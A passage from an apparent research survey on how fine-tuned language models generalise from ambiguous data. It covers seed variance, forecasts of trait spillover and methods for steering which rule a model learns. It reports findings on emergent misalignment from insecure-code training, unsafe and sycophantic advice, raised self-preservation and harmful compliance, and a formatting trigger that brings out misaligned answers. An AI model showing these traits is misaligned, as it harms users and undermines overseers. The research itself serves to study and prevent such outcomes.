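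The other task gives a cleaner measure of chance, because its 79 models differ essentially only in their seeds. Each model turns a statement such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into a question. A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and either rule gives the correct question on the training data. But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first-verb rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

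All 79 models scored perfectly in-domain, but they formed two groups on the conflict test. The published figures imply that 53 mostly favoured the main-clause rule and 26 did not. Someone who knew everything except the seed could therefore have predicted a model's rule about 67% of the time at best.

Li and colleagues also tested whether they could tell which group a model belongs to from its behaviour on ordinary inputs. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. Some question models had a head that usually focused on the main-clause auxiliary. Of the 59 models with such a head, 45 favoured the main-clause rule, compared with eight of the 20 without one. A prediction based only on the head would be right for 72% of the models, only slightly better than always guessing the more common rule.

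The signal was stronger in the bracket task. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that tracked nesting errors leaned toward the nesting rule, although about a third of the models that leaned that way had no such head. To test prediction on new models, the researchers measured how often a method ranked a nesting model above one from another group. Predictions based on the heads did so 85% of the time, compared with 95% for predictions based on the training settings alone. For models with settings that the method had not seen, the figures were 73% and 54%, so the heads add information.

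These predictions can only be made after training, because an untrained model has no such heads to inspect. They could help a developer who can't think of the right conflict test, but chance still limits forecasts made before training. The heads also don't always cause the behaviour. Disabling one type made models follow the nesting rule more often.

### How a small early lead decides the rule

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the network having many equally attractive solutions, so the initial weights and the order of the data determine which one it reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work on the same 100 copies supports this. The copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

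A small change to the earlier gradient starvation example shows how chance can determine which solution a network learns. Suppose two equally strong features always occur together. The network has two layers, and each feature contributes u² to the score, where u is the feature's weight in both layers. The gradient for u is proportional to u, so the larger weight grows faster and the ratio between the two weights stays at its starting value.

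If the weights start at 0.02 and 0.01, the two features contribute 4 and 1 to the score by the time it reaches 5. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 98% when only the first feature is present and 73% when only the second is. Swapping the starting weights reverses these results but doesn't change the training loss.

The order of the examples can also give one rule an early lead. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), pretrained image models learned to judge whether two shapes match, and only the order of the data was random. In each of the two best-performing settings, most of the five runs did well on new kinds of image, but one or two did much worse on every new kind.

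In the two-layer example, chance matters only because the features are almost equally strong. If the second feature were about 14% stronger, it would make up for starting at half the size. If it were twice as strong, it would provide nearly 99% of the final score. The seed should therefore matter most when the competing features are about equally easy to learn.

### Large pretrained models and LoRA

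Pretraining could reduce the role of chance by making one feature much easier to learn than the others. But pretraining also depends on a random seed, and Yang and Park (2026) compared the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed, and then taught each one to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from the two groups.

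The models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but their best test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. The fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed, except in models close to the boundary between success and failure. About one in six of the 278 models were that close.

A developer working with one released model can treat its pretraining as fixed, so only the fine-tuning seed is left to chance. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because two models can respond differently to the same examples even if their designers made all the same choices. Yang and Park saw some of this variation in Pythia, a family of public language models. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, ten versions with 410 million parameters ranged from 30% to 54% correct on questions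 that required combining two facts.

For much larger models, the most direct evidence concerns emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used LoRA to fine-tune 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. Another model rated the alignment of their completions of 240 sentences on a scale from 0 to 10. For five of the models, the table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version. The other seven showed no emergent misalignment.

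| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein count the last three models as inconsistent because the effect was significant with only one seed. That may overstate the difference between runs, since a gap of 0.99 was not significant in one model while a gap of 1.00 was in another. All ten gaps are in the same direction, so the seed seems to have changed mainly the strength of the effect. The second seed gave the larger gap in all five models. If the seed affected each model independently, all five would agree on which seed gave the larger gap only one time in 16. One possible reason for the agreement is that the seed put the examples in the same order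 for every model.

Other measurements also show effects that are consistent in direction but vary in strength. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. The differences between seeds were larger in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which fine-tuned Llama-2 on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. Performance held up with one seed, fell by 11% with another and collapsed with a third.

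The spread also depends on the training settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 seeds on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. At learning rates fixed in advance, the spread across seeds differed fivefold between the two methods, and LoRA had some unusually poor runs. At learning rates chosen for the task, every LoRA run came within one percentage point of the median for full fine-tuning.

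Some results suggest that large models have few alternative solutions that they could reach by chance. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule and found no better-aligned solution, and the apparent differences between their runs shrank as they asked more test questions. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* also found a steady relation between a trait's in-domain and out-of-domain rates. For each of 14 pairs of domains, one line explained at least 90% of the variation across five models and many training settings, once the rates were on a suitable scale. If some runs had learned a narrow lesson and others a broad one, the points would probably have been more scattered. Chance could still make the trait stronger or weaker in both domains, which would move a model along the line.

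These findings concern how strongly a model takes on a harmful or sycophantic trait, so they are weaker evidence about cases like the four scientists, where several specific features compete. None of the large-model studies above ran a conflict test between such features over many seeds. A language model may well be about equally likely to learn nationality, century or profession.

### Findings that rest on one run

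*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Terry's sports-team study, for example, used one run per dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 datasets, with one run for each of the 104 combinations. Its error bars reflect variation in the test data but not between runs, which can seriously understate the uncertainty. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of 3.4 percentage points, and the variation from training was about twice as large.

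Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, also used one run per condition. They trained three models toward each of 24 traits and measured spillover, the change in one trait caused by training another. After supervised fine-tuning, the spillover patterns had an average rank correlation of 0.69 between models. Random variation alone would not produce such agreement, so much of the pattern must be repeatable. The spillover measured for any single pair of traits is less certain. Hunter and colleagues say it is unclear how well an ideal forecaster could do.

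Zhao and colleagues also trained their 120 models with one run per combination of model, behaviour and system prompt. Their main result is a correlation across many prompts, which random variation between runs would normally weaken rather than create. Single runs are a bigger problem when a conclusion depends on comparing a few of them. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), results seemed to improve steadily with more training data under one seed, but the average over three new seeds was flat.

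Striking results picked out of a large search are especially likely to be partly due to luck. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output to see whether traits such as superstitious optimism would grow stronger. In one group of experiments, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. The researchers used new random seeds to repeat some of the rare successes from another group, and found the effect fragile.

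A few repeats leave a lot of uncertainty. If three runs all learn "British", the probability that another run would learn a different rule could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit falls to 45% after five matching runs, 26% after ten and 5% after 59. Estimates of the spread between runs are unreliable too. In *AQLoRA* (2026), the variance of one fine-tuning method seemed to be 71 times that of another after three runs of each, but a fourth run reduced the ratio to 1.9.

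Reusing a seed may not reproduce a model. Three *AQLoRA* runs with the same seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds, because some calculations did not give identical results each time. A developer whose model learns the intended rule by luck should therefore save the model's weights as well as the seed.

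## Forecasting the result before training

In the autumn of 2026, researchers scored several forecasting methods against the results of real fine-tunes. Nearly all of these methods forecast how strongly a named trait will spread. For example, a developer might ask whether a model trained to be more cooperative will also become more willing to help with harmful requests. Here, someone has already decided that the training teaches cooperation. A developer whose data fit several rules has a harder problem because they don't yet know which trait to ask about.

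### Measuring spillover between 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, self-preservation and a taste for risk. For each trait, they collected questions and had a language model write answers that showed the trait strongly. They used fifty of these answers for training and at least 100 other questions for testing. They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before post-training), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. After fine-tuning a model toward one trait, they tested it on all 24.

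A judge model gave every answer a score s from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = z_B(after training on A) − z_B(before training)

where

z_B = (1/σ_B) × the average of ln(q / (1 − q)) over the test questions, with q = (s + 0.5)/101

The logarithm stretches the two ends of the scale, where a small change in score can be a large change in behaviour. Dividing by σ_B puts all the traits in the same units. σ_B is the standard deviation of the logarithms across the original model and its altered versions. If σ_B is 2 and every answer gets the same score, a rise in that score from 20 to 40 gives a spillover of 0.48, while a rise from 1 to 5 gives 0.67.

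Some spillovers were large and unwelcome. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, averaged over the three models. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. In a typical run, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the trained one.

A forecast assigns a number to each ordered pair of traits, and its score is the rank correlation between those numbers and the measured spillovers. The table gives the scores for forecasts of supervised fine-tuning. The last column estimates how often each forecast would correctly pick the larger of two spillovers, which guessing would do half the time. This estimate comes from the correlation and assumes that forecasts and results both follow bell curves.

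| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation | Picks the larger of two |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tune on the other two models | 0.71 | 76% |
| Examples in the prompt, base model | 0.67 | 74% |
| System prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning toward the same trait | 0.42 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | 0.21 to 0.35 | 57% to 62% |
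| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 | 62% |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecast of itself | 0.23 | 58% |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 | 56% |
| Examples in the prompt, tuned model | 0.16 | 55% |

Random variation between single runs probably lowers all of these figures somewhat.

### Why trial runs on other models did best

The best forecast came from running the same fine-tune on other models. A developer planning an expensive fine-tune could therefore try the data on a cheaper model first. This method requires some training, but it still gives a forecast before the expensive run.

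However, all three models learned from the same answers, so they may have agreed partly because of details in them that had little to do with the intended trait. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers that three other models had written without aiming at any trait. Llama's traits tended to move toward those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 when Qwen3-8B had written them and 0.71 when GPT-4.1 mini had. With Nemotron's answers it was 0.38, no better than chance.

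The writer's identity is another feature that all the examples in a dataset can share, so a developer who trains on their own examples of cooperation shouldn't assume that they will see the published spillovers for cooperation.

A system prompt that simply asked for the trait took almost no effort to test and forecast the result fairly well, but an even cruder forecast matched its score of 0.58. Hunter and colleagues averaged the spillover onto each trait from all the other fine-tunes of the same model, and called this average "drift". The drift forecast for a trait is nearly the same whatever the new training data contain.

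Qwen3.5-9B drifted toward claiming sentience more often, refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less care for the user. Across the 24 traits, this drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the tuned one. Fine-tuning toward almost anything seems to undo part of this model's post-training.

Measuring drift is useful because a developer can do it once and apply the result to later datasets. But drift would give the same forecast for a dataset of bird names as for one of favourite scientists. A method can therefore score well on this test without predicting how the effects of two datasets will differ. Subtracting drift from the results before scoring the forecasts would better test whether a method can predict those differences.

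Spillover also depends on the type of training. Reinforcement learning toward a trait and supervised fine-tuning on examples of it produced spillover patterns that correlated at only 0.42. The best forecast for reinforcement learning again came from the results of the same kind of training on other models, with a correlation of 0.63.

The correlation with the reverse effect was 0.56 for reinforcement learning but only 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. If effects were symmetric, a developer could train a model to seek power, note which harmless traits rose with power-seeking, and be careful about training for those. In supervised fine-tuning, this safety check would miss many of the harmless traits that increase power-seeking when trained.

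It isn't clear why the two kinds of training differ. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and this framework might help explain the difference.

### Borrowing from human psychology

If a model's traits correlate as people's do, published correlations between human traits should predict how training a model on one trait changes its others. For instance, people who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on narcissism, so training a model toward one should reduce the other. Hunter and colleagues had Claude turn a list of such findings into a full set of forecasts. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.32 with the results, and 0.41 for the pairs of traits with the strongest human evidence.

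Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly the forecast of 0.60. But training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08, against the same forecast. A correlation between two human traits is the same in both directions, so it can't forecast this difference.

Models trained for cooperation became less agreeable and less caring toward the user, the opposite of the prediction based on human psychology.

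Hunter and colleagues think the overall result partly supports the persona selection model. They say the model is far from a complete account, since it does not explain why supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the same trait have different side effects.

### Language models as forecasters

Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts after reading the test questions, the judge's instructions and the system prompts for each trait, but none of the results. Hunter and colleagues had it repeat the forecasts under different theories. In one version, they told it that a model learns the simplest feature that fits the data, in another that fine-tuning shifts the assistant's persona, and in a third that models learn surface style. In two versions, they gave it no theory.

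The best scores, 0.34 to 0.35, came from the versions without a theory and from one based on subliminal learning. One of the versions without a theory scored from 0.29 to 0.35 across repeated runs, so the differences among the leading versions mean little.

These scores are also weak evidence about the theories, because they depend on how well Claude could apply each one. For example, a forecaster who believes that models learn the surface style of their examples would need to see the training answers, but the materials that Hunter and colleagues list do not include them.

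This may be one reason Claude did so much worse than the frontier model that scored 86% on Ye and colleagues' datasets. That model could read the training data. Ye and colleagues had also searched for datasets with strong effects, whereas many of the spillovers between these 24 traits are small and hard to rank.

The three models also forecast their own spillover by predicting, for each pair of traits, whether training toward one would raise, lower or not affect the other. Some prompts gave five training examples instead of the trait's name. The correlations were 0.23 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.25 for its base version and 0.24 for Nemotron. The models got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude's best version.

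Experiments on self-prediction give only limited reason to expect a model to be better at forecasting its own fine-tuning. In those experiments, models fine-tuned to predict their own answers did so better than a different model trained on records of the same behaviour, even when the other model was generally stronger. But this worked only for simple tasks, and the models were predicting their current behaviour, whereas a model forecasting its own fine-tuning has to describe a model that does not exist yet.

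### An open contest and its scoring dispute

Before releasing these results, a member of Hunter's group invited the public to predict some of them. Entrants could upload numerical predictions or write an explanation of how spillover works, which Claude converted into numbers. The score was the average of two rank correlations, one for models trained to show more of a trait and one for models trained to show less. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports the outcome for 16 entries, including the group's own.

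First place depended on how the scoring treated blank predictions. Quine, an outside entry, had left 672 predictions blank, more than half of the total. The organiser had meant a blank to count as zero, a forecast of no spillover, but the scoring program ignored blanks. Quine came first with 0.36 with blanks ignored. When they counted as zero, it came fifth with 0.28, and the forecast from human psychology led with 0.30. The organiser declared Quine the winner as the best outside entry, which it was under either rule.

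Treating a blank as a forecast of zero would penalise forecasters who answer only when confident, and a developer may well prefer such forecasters. But ignoring blanks compares entries on different sets of questions, and an entrant can raise their score by answering only the easy ones. Reporting the share of questions answered beside the score would have avoided most of the problem.

Quine's lead over the best of the group's own entries was within the margin of error. The organisers put the highest achievable score at about 0.85, so even on the most generous reading of the contest, the entries missed a great deal of the spillover that could have been predicted. The two lowest entries scored 0.19, and one of them was the forecast based on simplicity bias.

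### A line between in-domain and out-of-domain rates

Spillover concerns different traits. A developer may instead want to know how far a single trait will travel to new subjects. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, researchers fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They then measured how often each model showed the trait in the training domain and in others, such as cooking or home repairs. The two rates roughly follow

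Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the in-domain rate and p_out the out-of-domain rate. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Its inverse, the probit transform, turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Each pair of domains has its own intercept α and slope β.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a pair has an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6. If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of the in-domain questions, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, so the predicted rate outside the domain is Φ(0.1), or about 54%. An in-domain rate of 50% gives a predicted rate of about 31%, and 98% gives about 77%.

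The close fit of these lines across models is less impressive because the researchers varied the learning rate a millionfold. The points therefore range from models that had learned almost nothing, where both rates are bound to be low, to models that had learned the trait thoroughly, where both tend to be high.

A harder test is to fit the line on four models and use it to forecast the fifth. The researchers did this for every model and pair of domains and scored the forecasts by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so a forecast of 54% would mean roughly 44% to 64%.

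Some forecasts failed badly. For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 tests did worse than the average. When OLMo-3-7B-Instruct trained on extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. A developer who relied on those four would have expected much more unsafe medical advice from a well-trained OLMo than it gave.

The rates also depend on the judge. When the researchers applied the stricter criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment, the highest in-domain rate fell from 98% to about 25%, but the points still lay close to a line with a similar slope. The relationship therefore seems fairly robust, although a line fitted to one judge's scores shouldn't be used with another's.

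A developer needs an in-domain rate from the trained model to use the line, so the method saves testing rather than training. It can still give a forecast before training if the developer can assume the in-domain rate. This is often reasonable, since someone who trains a behaviour usually intends the model to show it almost every time. The developer also needs a line for the right trait and pair of domains, so somebody must already have fine-tuned and tested other models on them.

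### Training only the last three layers

Most changes to the training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line's slope much. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning, or changing the weight decay, altered the slope by at most 0.13. These changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it.

Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. When the researchers trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope for all ten pairs of domains with unsafe advice.

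A lower slope does not guarantee less unsafe advice, because the intercept can change too. The researchers therefore compared pairs of models whose in-domain rates of unsafe advice were within two percentage points of each other, one trained in its first three layers and the other in its last three. Over 1,450 comparisons, the model trained in its last three layers was less unsafe outside the training domain 63% of the time, but the median difference was about two points.

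However, many of these models had barely learned the trait. In the 376 comparisons where both models gave unsafe answers to at least half of the in-domain questions, training the last three layers lowered the out-of-domain rate 94% of the time, with a median reduction of 28 points.

Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. But training later layers gave lower slopes for an ordinary task too, answering questions about a passage of text, so restricting training to them might also limit the spread of skills that a developer wants.

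The cause is unknown. When the researchers added an "unsafe" direction to the model's internal activity instead of training the model, the slope did not fall steadily with depth. This is some evidence against one possible explanation, that later layers have less access to the features that make a trait broad.

If the developer trains only the last few layers, a line fitted to results from ordinary fine-tunes will overestimate how far unsafe advice will spread.

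### Can examples in the prompt stand in for fine-tuning?

Putting training examples in the prompt takes seconds and doesn't change the model's weights. The developer also doesn't need to know what the examples teach, as they would to write a system prompt that asks for a trait. If models learned the same thing from examples in the prompt as from fine-tuning on them, a developer could test for unwanted lessons before training.

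*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, gives the best evidence that prompting a model with examples can have effects like those of fine-tuning on them. They put harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as where he was born, into the prompt as questions and answers in which the speaker was not named. After roughly six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler about half the time. Its average alignment score also fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, but only from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. Fine-tuning on such facts has a similar effect.

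Berczi and colleagues explain both effects with a version of the persona mixture in which each fact multiplies the odds that the speaker is Hitler. This multiplication produces the sudden switch they observed.

They also found that evidence in the prompt could counteract a fine-tune. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled its prompt with answers that an ordinary AI assistant would give. These answers recovered about 68% of the lost alignment when the model had trained for two passes through the data, and about 14% when it had trained for five. One would expect this if prompts and fine-tuning shift the same odds and longer training shifts them further.

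But the method failed on the datasets that most resemble a typical narrow fine-tune. Putting up to 90 examples of outdated bird names, old German names for cities or Israeli dishes in the prompt produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples have to point to a character the model learned well during pretraining, such as Hitler, rather than to "someone who uses old bird names".

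A developer who had tested the bird names this way before fine-tuning GPT-4.1 would probably have judged them safe. But the comparison is fair only if the prompt and the fine-tune use the same model. The bird names had little effect on small open models even after fine-tuning, so for some models it could be roughly right to predict no change from the prompt test.

A reader who tried to repeat the Hitler experiment raised a different objection, suspecting that Llama was following an implied instruction to play a part. It sometimes wrote that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of somebody, and then predicted what that person would think. Berczi and colleagues agreed that personas induced by a prompt are largely role-play, but said their early experiments suggest that fine-tuned ones are less so. They still consider the two related, because the model takes on the character's typical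 behaviour in both cases.

Even if a prompted model is only playing a part, its behaviour can help forecast the result of fine-tuning if that part is the one fine-tuning would instil. Hunter and colleagues put eight examples of a trait in the prompt and compared the resulting spillover with that from fine-tuning the same model. The correlation was 0.67 for the base model and 0.16 for its tuned version. The examples also failed to raise the intended trait by the required minimum in 6 of 24 cases for the tuned model and 2 of 24 for the base model.

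A likely reason is that a base model continues the pattern in its prompt, while a chat model has learned to answer each new question as an assistant, whatever the earlier answers were like. Most developers fine-tune chat models, for which the method works worst. They could put their examples into the base version's prompt instead, but the 0.67 figure applies only to forecasts of the base model's own fine-tuning.

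Other research gives reasons to doubt that learning from the prompt and supervised fine-tuning are interchangeable. Lee, Sabran and Saxe treat them as two distinct learning algorithms and compare how each one's preferences develop. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and then gave it examples of unfamiliar ones in the prompt. The model selected a function of a kind it had seen in pretraining, and could perform poorly when none was suitable.

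If the same is true of large language models, a prompt should approximate fine-tuning well when training would only bring out something the model already has, such as a famous persona, but poorly when training would build a new association. That would explain after the fact why the method worked for Hitler and failed for the bird names, but to forecast a result, a developer would need to know before training which kind of fine-tune they had.

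### Training a model to make the forecast

Since examples in the prompt are an unreliable guide to the result of fine-tuning, some researchers have proposed training models to respond to them as a fine-tuned model would. They took 100 areas of advice, such as careers and finance, and fine-tuned copies of a small model, each on slightly harmful advice from one area. They recorded how each copy answered questions from the other areas. Then they put a few examples from one area in the original model's prompt and trained it to give the answers that the copy fine-tuned on that area had given.

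After this training on half of the areas, a model with four billion parameters predicted results for the rest better than the same model without the training, and better than forecasts that ignored which area a copy had been fine-tuned on. A model with half a billion parameters did not beat those simpler forecasts. Results were also encouraging for a second set of topics, in which the researchers trained models to state preferences about dinners, jobs or books.

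These are fairly easy cases. Anyone who knows about emergent misalignment could guess that training a model on harmful career advice leads it to give harmful financial advice. It also isn't surprising that a model that says its dream job is to be an artist says it handles stress with creative activities.

Forecasting was harder for a small model fine-tuned on former German names for cities now in Poland or Russia. After training, it named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an overly aggressive one. The forecaster, which had been trained on unrelated topics, answered Belgium and Montenegro. The untrained model with the examples in its prompt answered Ukraine and Russia. A developer could not have foreseen from either pair of answers that the city names would lead the fine-tuned model to answer as if the questions were about the Second World War.

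The researchers wanted to test the forecaster on more surprising effects, including the published ones, but could not reproduce them in models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method therefore remains untested on the effects that developers most need to forecast. Setting it up also takes a lot of compute, because every area in the forecaster's training data requires its own fine-tune, although the developer could reuse the trained forecaster for many later datasets.

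### Forecasting a conflict test

To forecast which rule the favourite-people model will learn, a developer has to predict its answers about Hawking, Pasteur and Dickens. A system prompt can't help, because to write it the developer would already have to choose between "you admire British people" and "you admire scientists". The probit line likewise could forecast how far a preference for British people will spread to questions about food or travel only after someone has established that the model learned "British".

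A developer can forecast the result without listing candidate features first by running the fine-tune on a cheaper model, putting examples in a model's prompt, or using a trained forecaster. In each case, the developer can ask the three questions and read the answers. Extractability probes can also rank candidate features, but only those the developer has listed.

The trial fine-tune looks like the most dependable of these methods because it forecast spillover well. But models with similar spillover can still learn different features from ambiguous data, as Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 seem to have done with the bird names. A trial model from the same family as the target would be safer, ideally trained with several seeds.

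None of the studies that scored these methods used a conflict test between features, so their correlations don't measure how often a developer would correctly predict "British" or "scientist". Running such a test would take fairly little work, because researchers have already written ambiguous examples for fine-tuning and for prompts, along with the questions that separate the candidate rules. They would need to give the same models the same examples both in prompts and through fine-tuning, add a trial fine-tune on a smaller model, and count how often each method predicted the rule that the full fine-tune learned.

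## Steering the choice through data and prompts

A developer who can't predict which rule a model will learn can still make the intended rule more likely. Most methods change the training examples or the prompts that go with them, but not the training algorithm.

### Choosing examples that separate the rules

Contrast examples take work to write, but two can be enough to single out the intended rule. Suppose the developer wants the model to learn "scientists", and the candidates are the eight rules that each require a different combination of "British", "nineteenth-century" and "scientist". A conversation in which the model names Albert Einstein as a favourite rules out every rule that requires a person to be British or from the nineteenth century. A second conversation, in which the model declines to name William Thackeray, rules out the rule that accepts anyone. Only "scientists" is left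 of the eight, although 32 of the full 128 rules still fit.

Einstein is a good choice because he has the intended attribute and neither of the other two. Thackeray has the other two but not the intended one. The same method works for other rules. It adds one favourite who has only the required attributes and, for each required attribute, one person who has every attribute except that one.

| Intended rule | Add as a favourite | Add as not a favourite |
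|---|---|---|
| scientists | Einstein | Thackeray |
| British scientists | Hawking | Pasteur, Thackeray |
| nineteenth-century British scientists | nobody | Hawking, Pasteur, Thackeray |

The recipe covers only the attributes on the developer's list, so "dead scientists" also fits all the examples in the first row.

A model can help find the examples worth adding. In active learning, the model picks unlabelled inputs for a person to label. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested this on classifiers with ambiguous training data, adding labels for the inputs on which each classifier was least certain. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels this way, while models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. The pretrained models tended to pick inputs that separated the possible tasks, such as objects against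 unusual backgrounds.

For the favourite-people model, a developer could fine-tune several copies with different seeds and look for names that get different answers. Copies that learned "British" and copies that learned "scientist" would give the same answer for James Joule but not for Thackeray or Einstein. This method would fail if every copy learned the same wrong rule, because their answers would all match.

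When contrast examples differ from the original data in several ways, the model can learn the wrong distinction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But with a system prompt to format answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. The chat examples differed from the insecure code in format as well as in harmfulness, so the data also fit the rule "be harmful when the prompt looks like a coding task". An obvious addition would be harmless answers to ordinary questions in the same Python format, which would not fit that rule.

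### Stating the rule in words

A developer can often describe the intended rule in a sentence more easily than they can collect examples of it. The simplest way to use that description is to put it in every training prompt. Gao and colleagues tried this on AmbiMath, their arithmetic task in which one rule uses the first number and the other uses the second. They stated which number the answer depends on, but left the model to work out the arithmetic. They did not include the sentence in the test prompts.

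The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B followed the intended rule. The first number was always in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the sentence could identify a number by its position or its language.

| Training method | First | Second | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3% | 34.7% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Intended rule in every prompt | 54.2% | 51.6% | 56.3% | 36.8% |
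| One instruction to follow the intended rule and avoid the other | 77.9% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Separate prompts for each rule, ordinary training | 60.0% | 84.2% | 62.1% | 96.3% |
| Contrastive Prior Steering | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.4% |

Stating the intended rule in every prompt helped little, and for the first number it made things worse. The model could produce every training answer without using the stated rule, much as Martin and Roger's classifier could classify without using its question.

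Contrastive Prior Steering, Gao and colleagues' own method, goes further than changing the prompts. It minimises

L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where L₀ is the ordinary loss on the examples. L₊ is the loss on the same answers when the prompt also states the intended rule, and L₋ is the loss when the prompt states the misleading rule instead. The constant λ sets the weight of both statements, and γ, which is 0.1 in the main experiments, keeps the last term small. Because of the minus sign, training makes the answer less likely after the misleading statement.

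The penalty is strange on AmbiMath, where the misleading rule also gives the right answer to every training example, so a model that obeyed the misleading statement perfectly would incur it. Yet the minus sign clearly matters, since the fourth method in the table differs only in having a plus sign there. Both statements matter too. When the intended rule was the first number, using either statement without the other gave about 65%, no better than the examples alone. Gao and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the effect lasts after the statements are removed.

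The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, a model had to diagnose patients from written cases, some of which included another person's early suggestion. The suggestion was right in 70% of the training cases that had one and wrong in the tests. Accuracy with a wrong suggestion was 37.0% after ordinary training, 43.7% with the guidance in every prompt and 45.2% with the full method, so most of the improvement came from the guidance alone. On the kind of misleading sentence pairs that most of the 100 copies of BERT got wrong, the method raised Llama's accuracy from 39.2% to 47.5%, which is still worse than guessing.

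The content of the statement also mattered. When the task was to recognise toxic comments, a short general rule about insults and attacks worked better than longer statements about one kind of toxicity.

For the favourite-people model, the two statements could be "the favourites are scientists of any country or century" and "the favourites are British". The method has only been shown to work on tasks with short, checkable answers, and a person's name is close to that kind of answer. It is unknown whether the method would also change the model's longer conversations.

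Paraphrasing a training prompt can change what a model learns. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) compared paraphrases of the same training prompt on several models. The choice of paraphrase barely affected performance on the training task but significantly affected performance on unseen tasks.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

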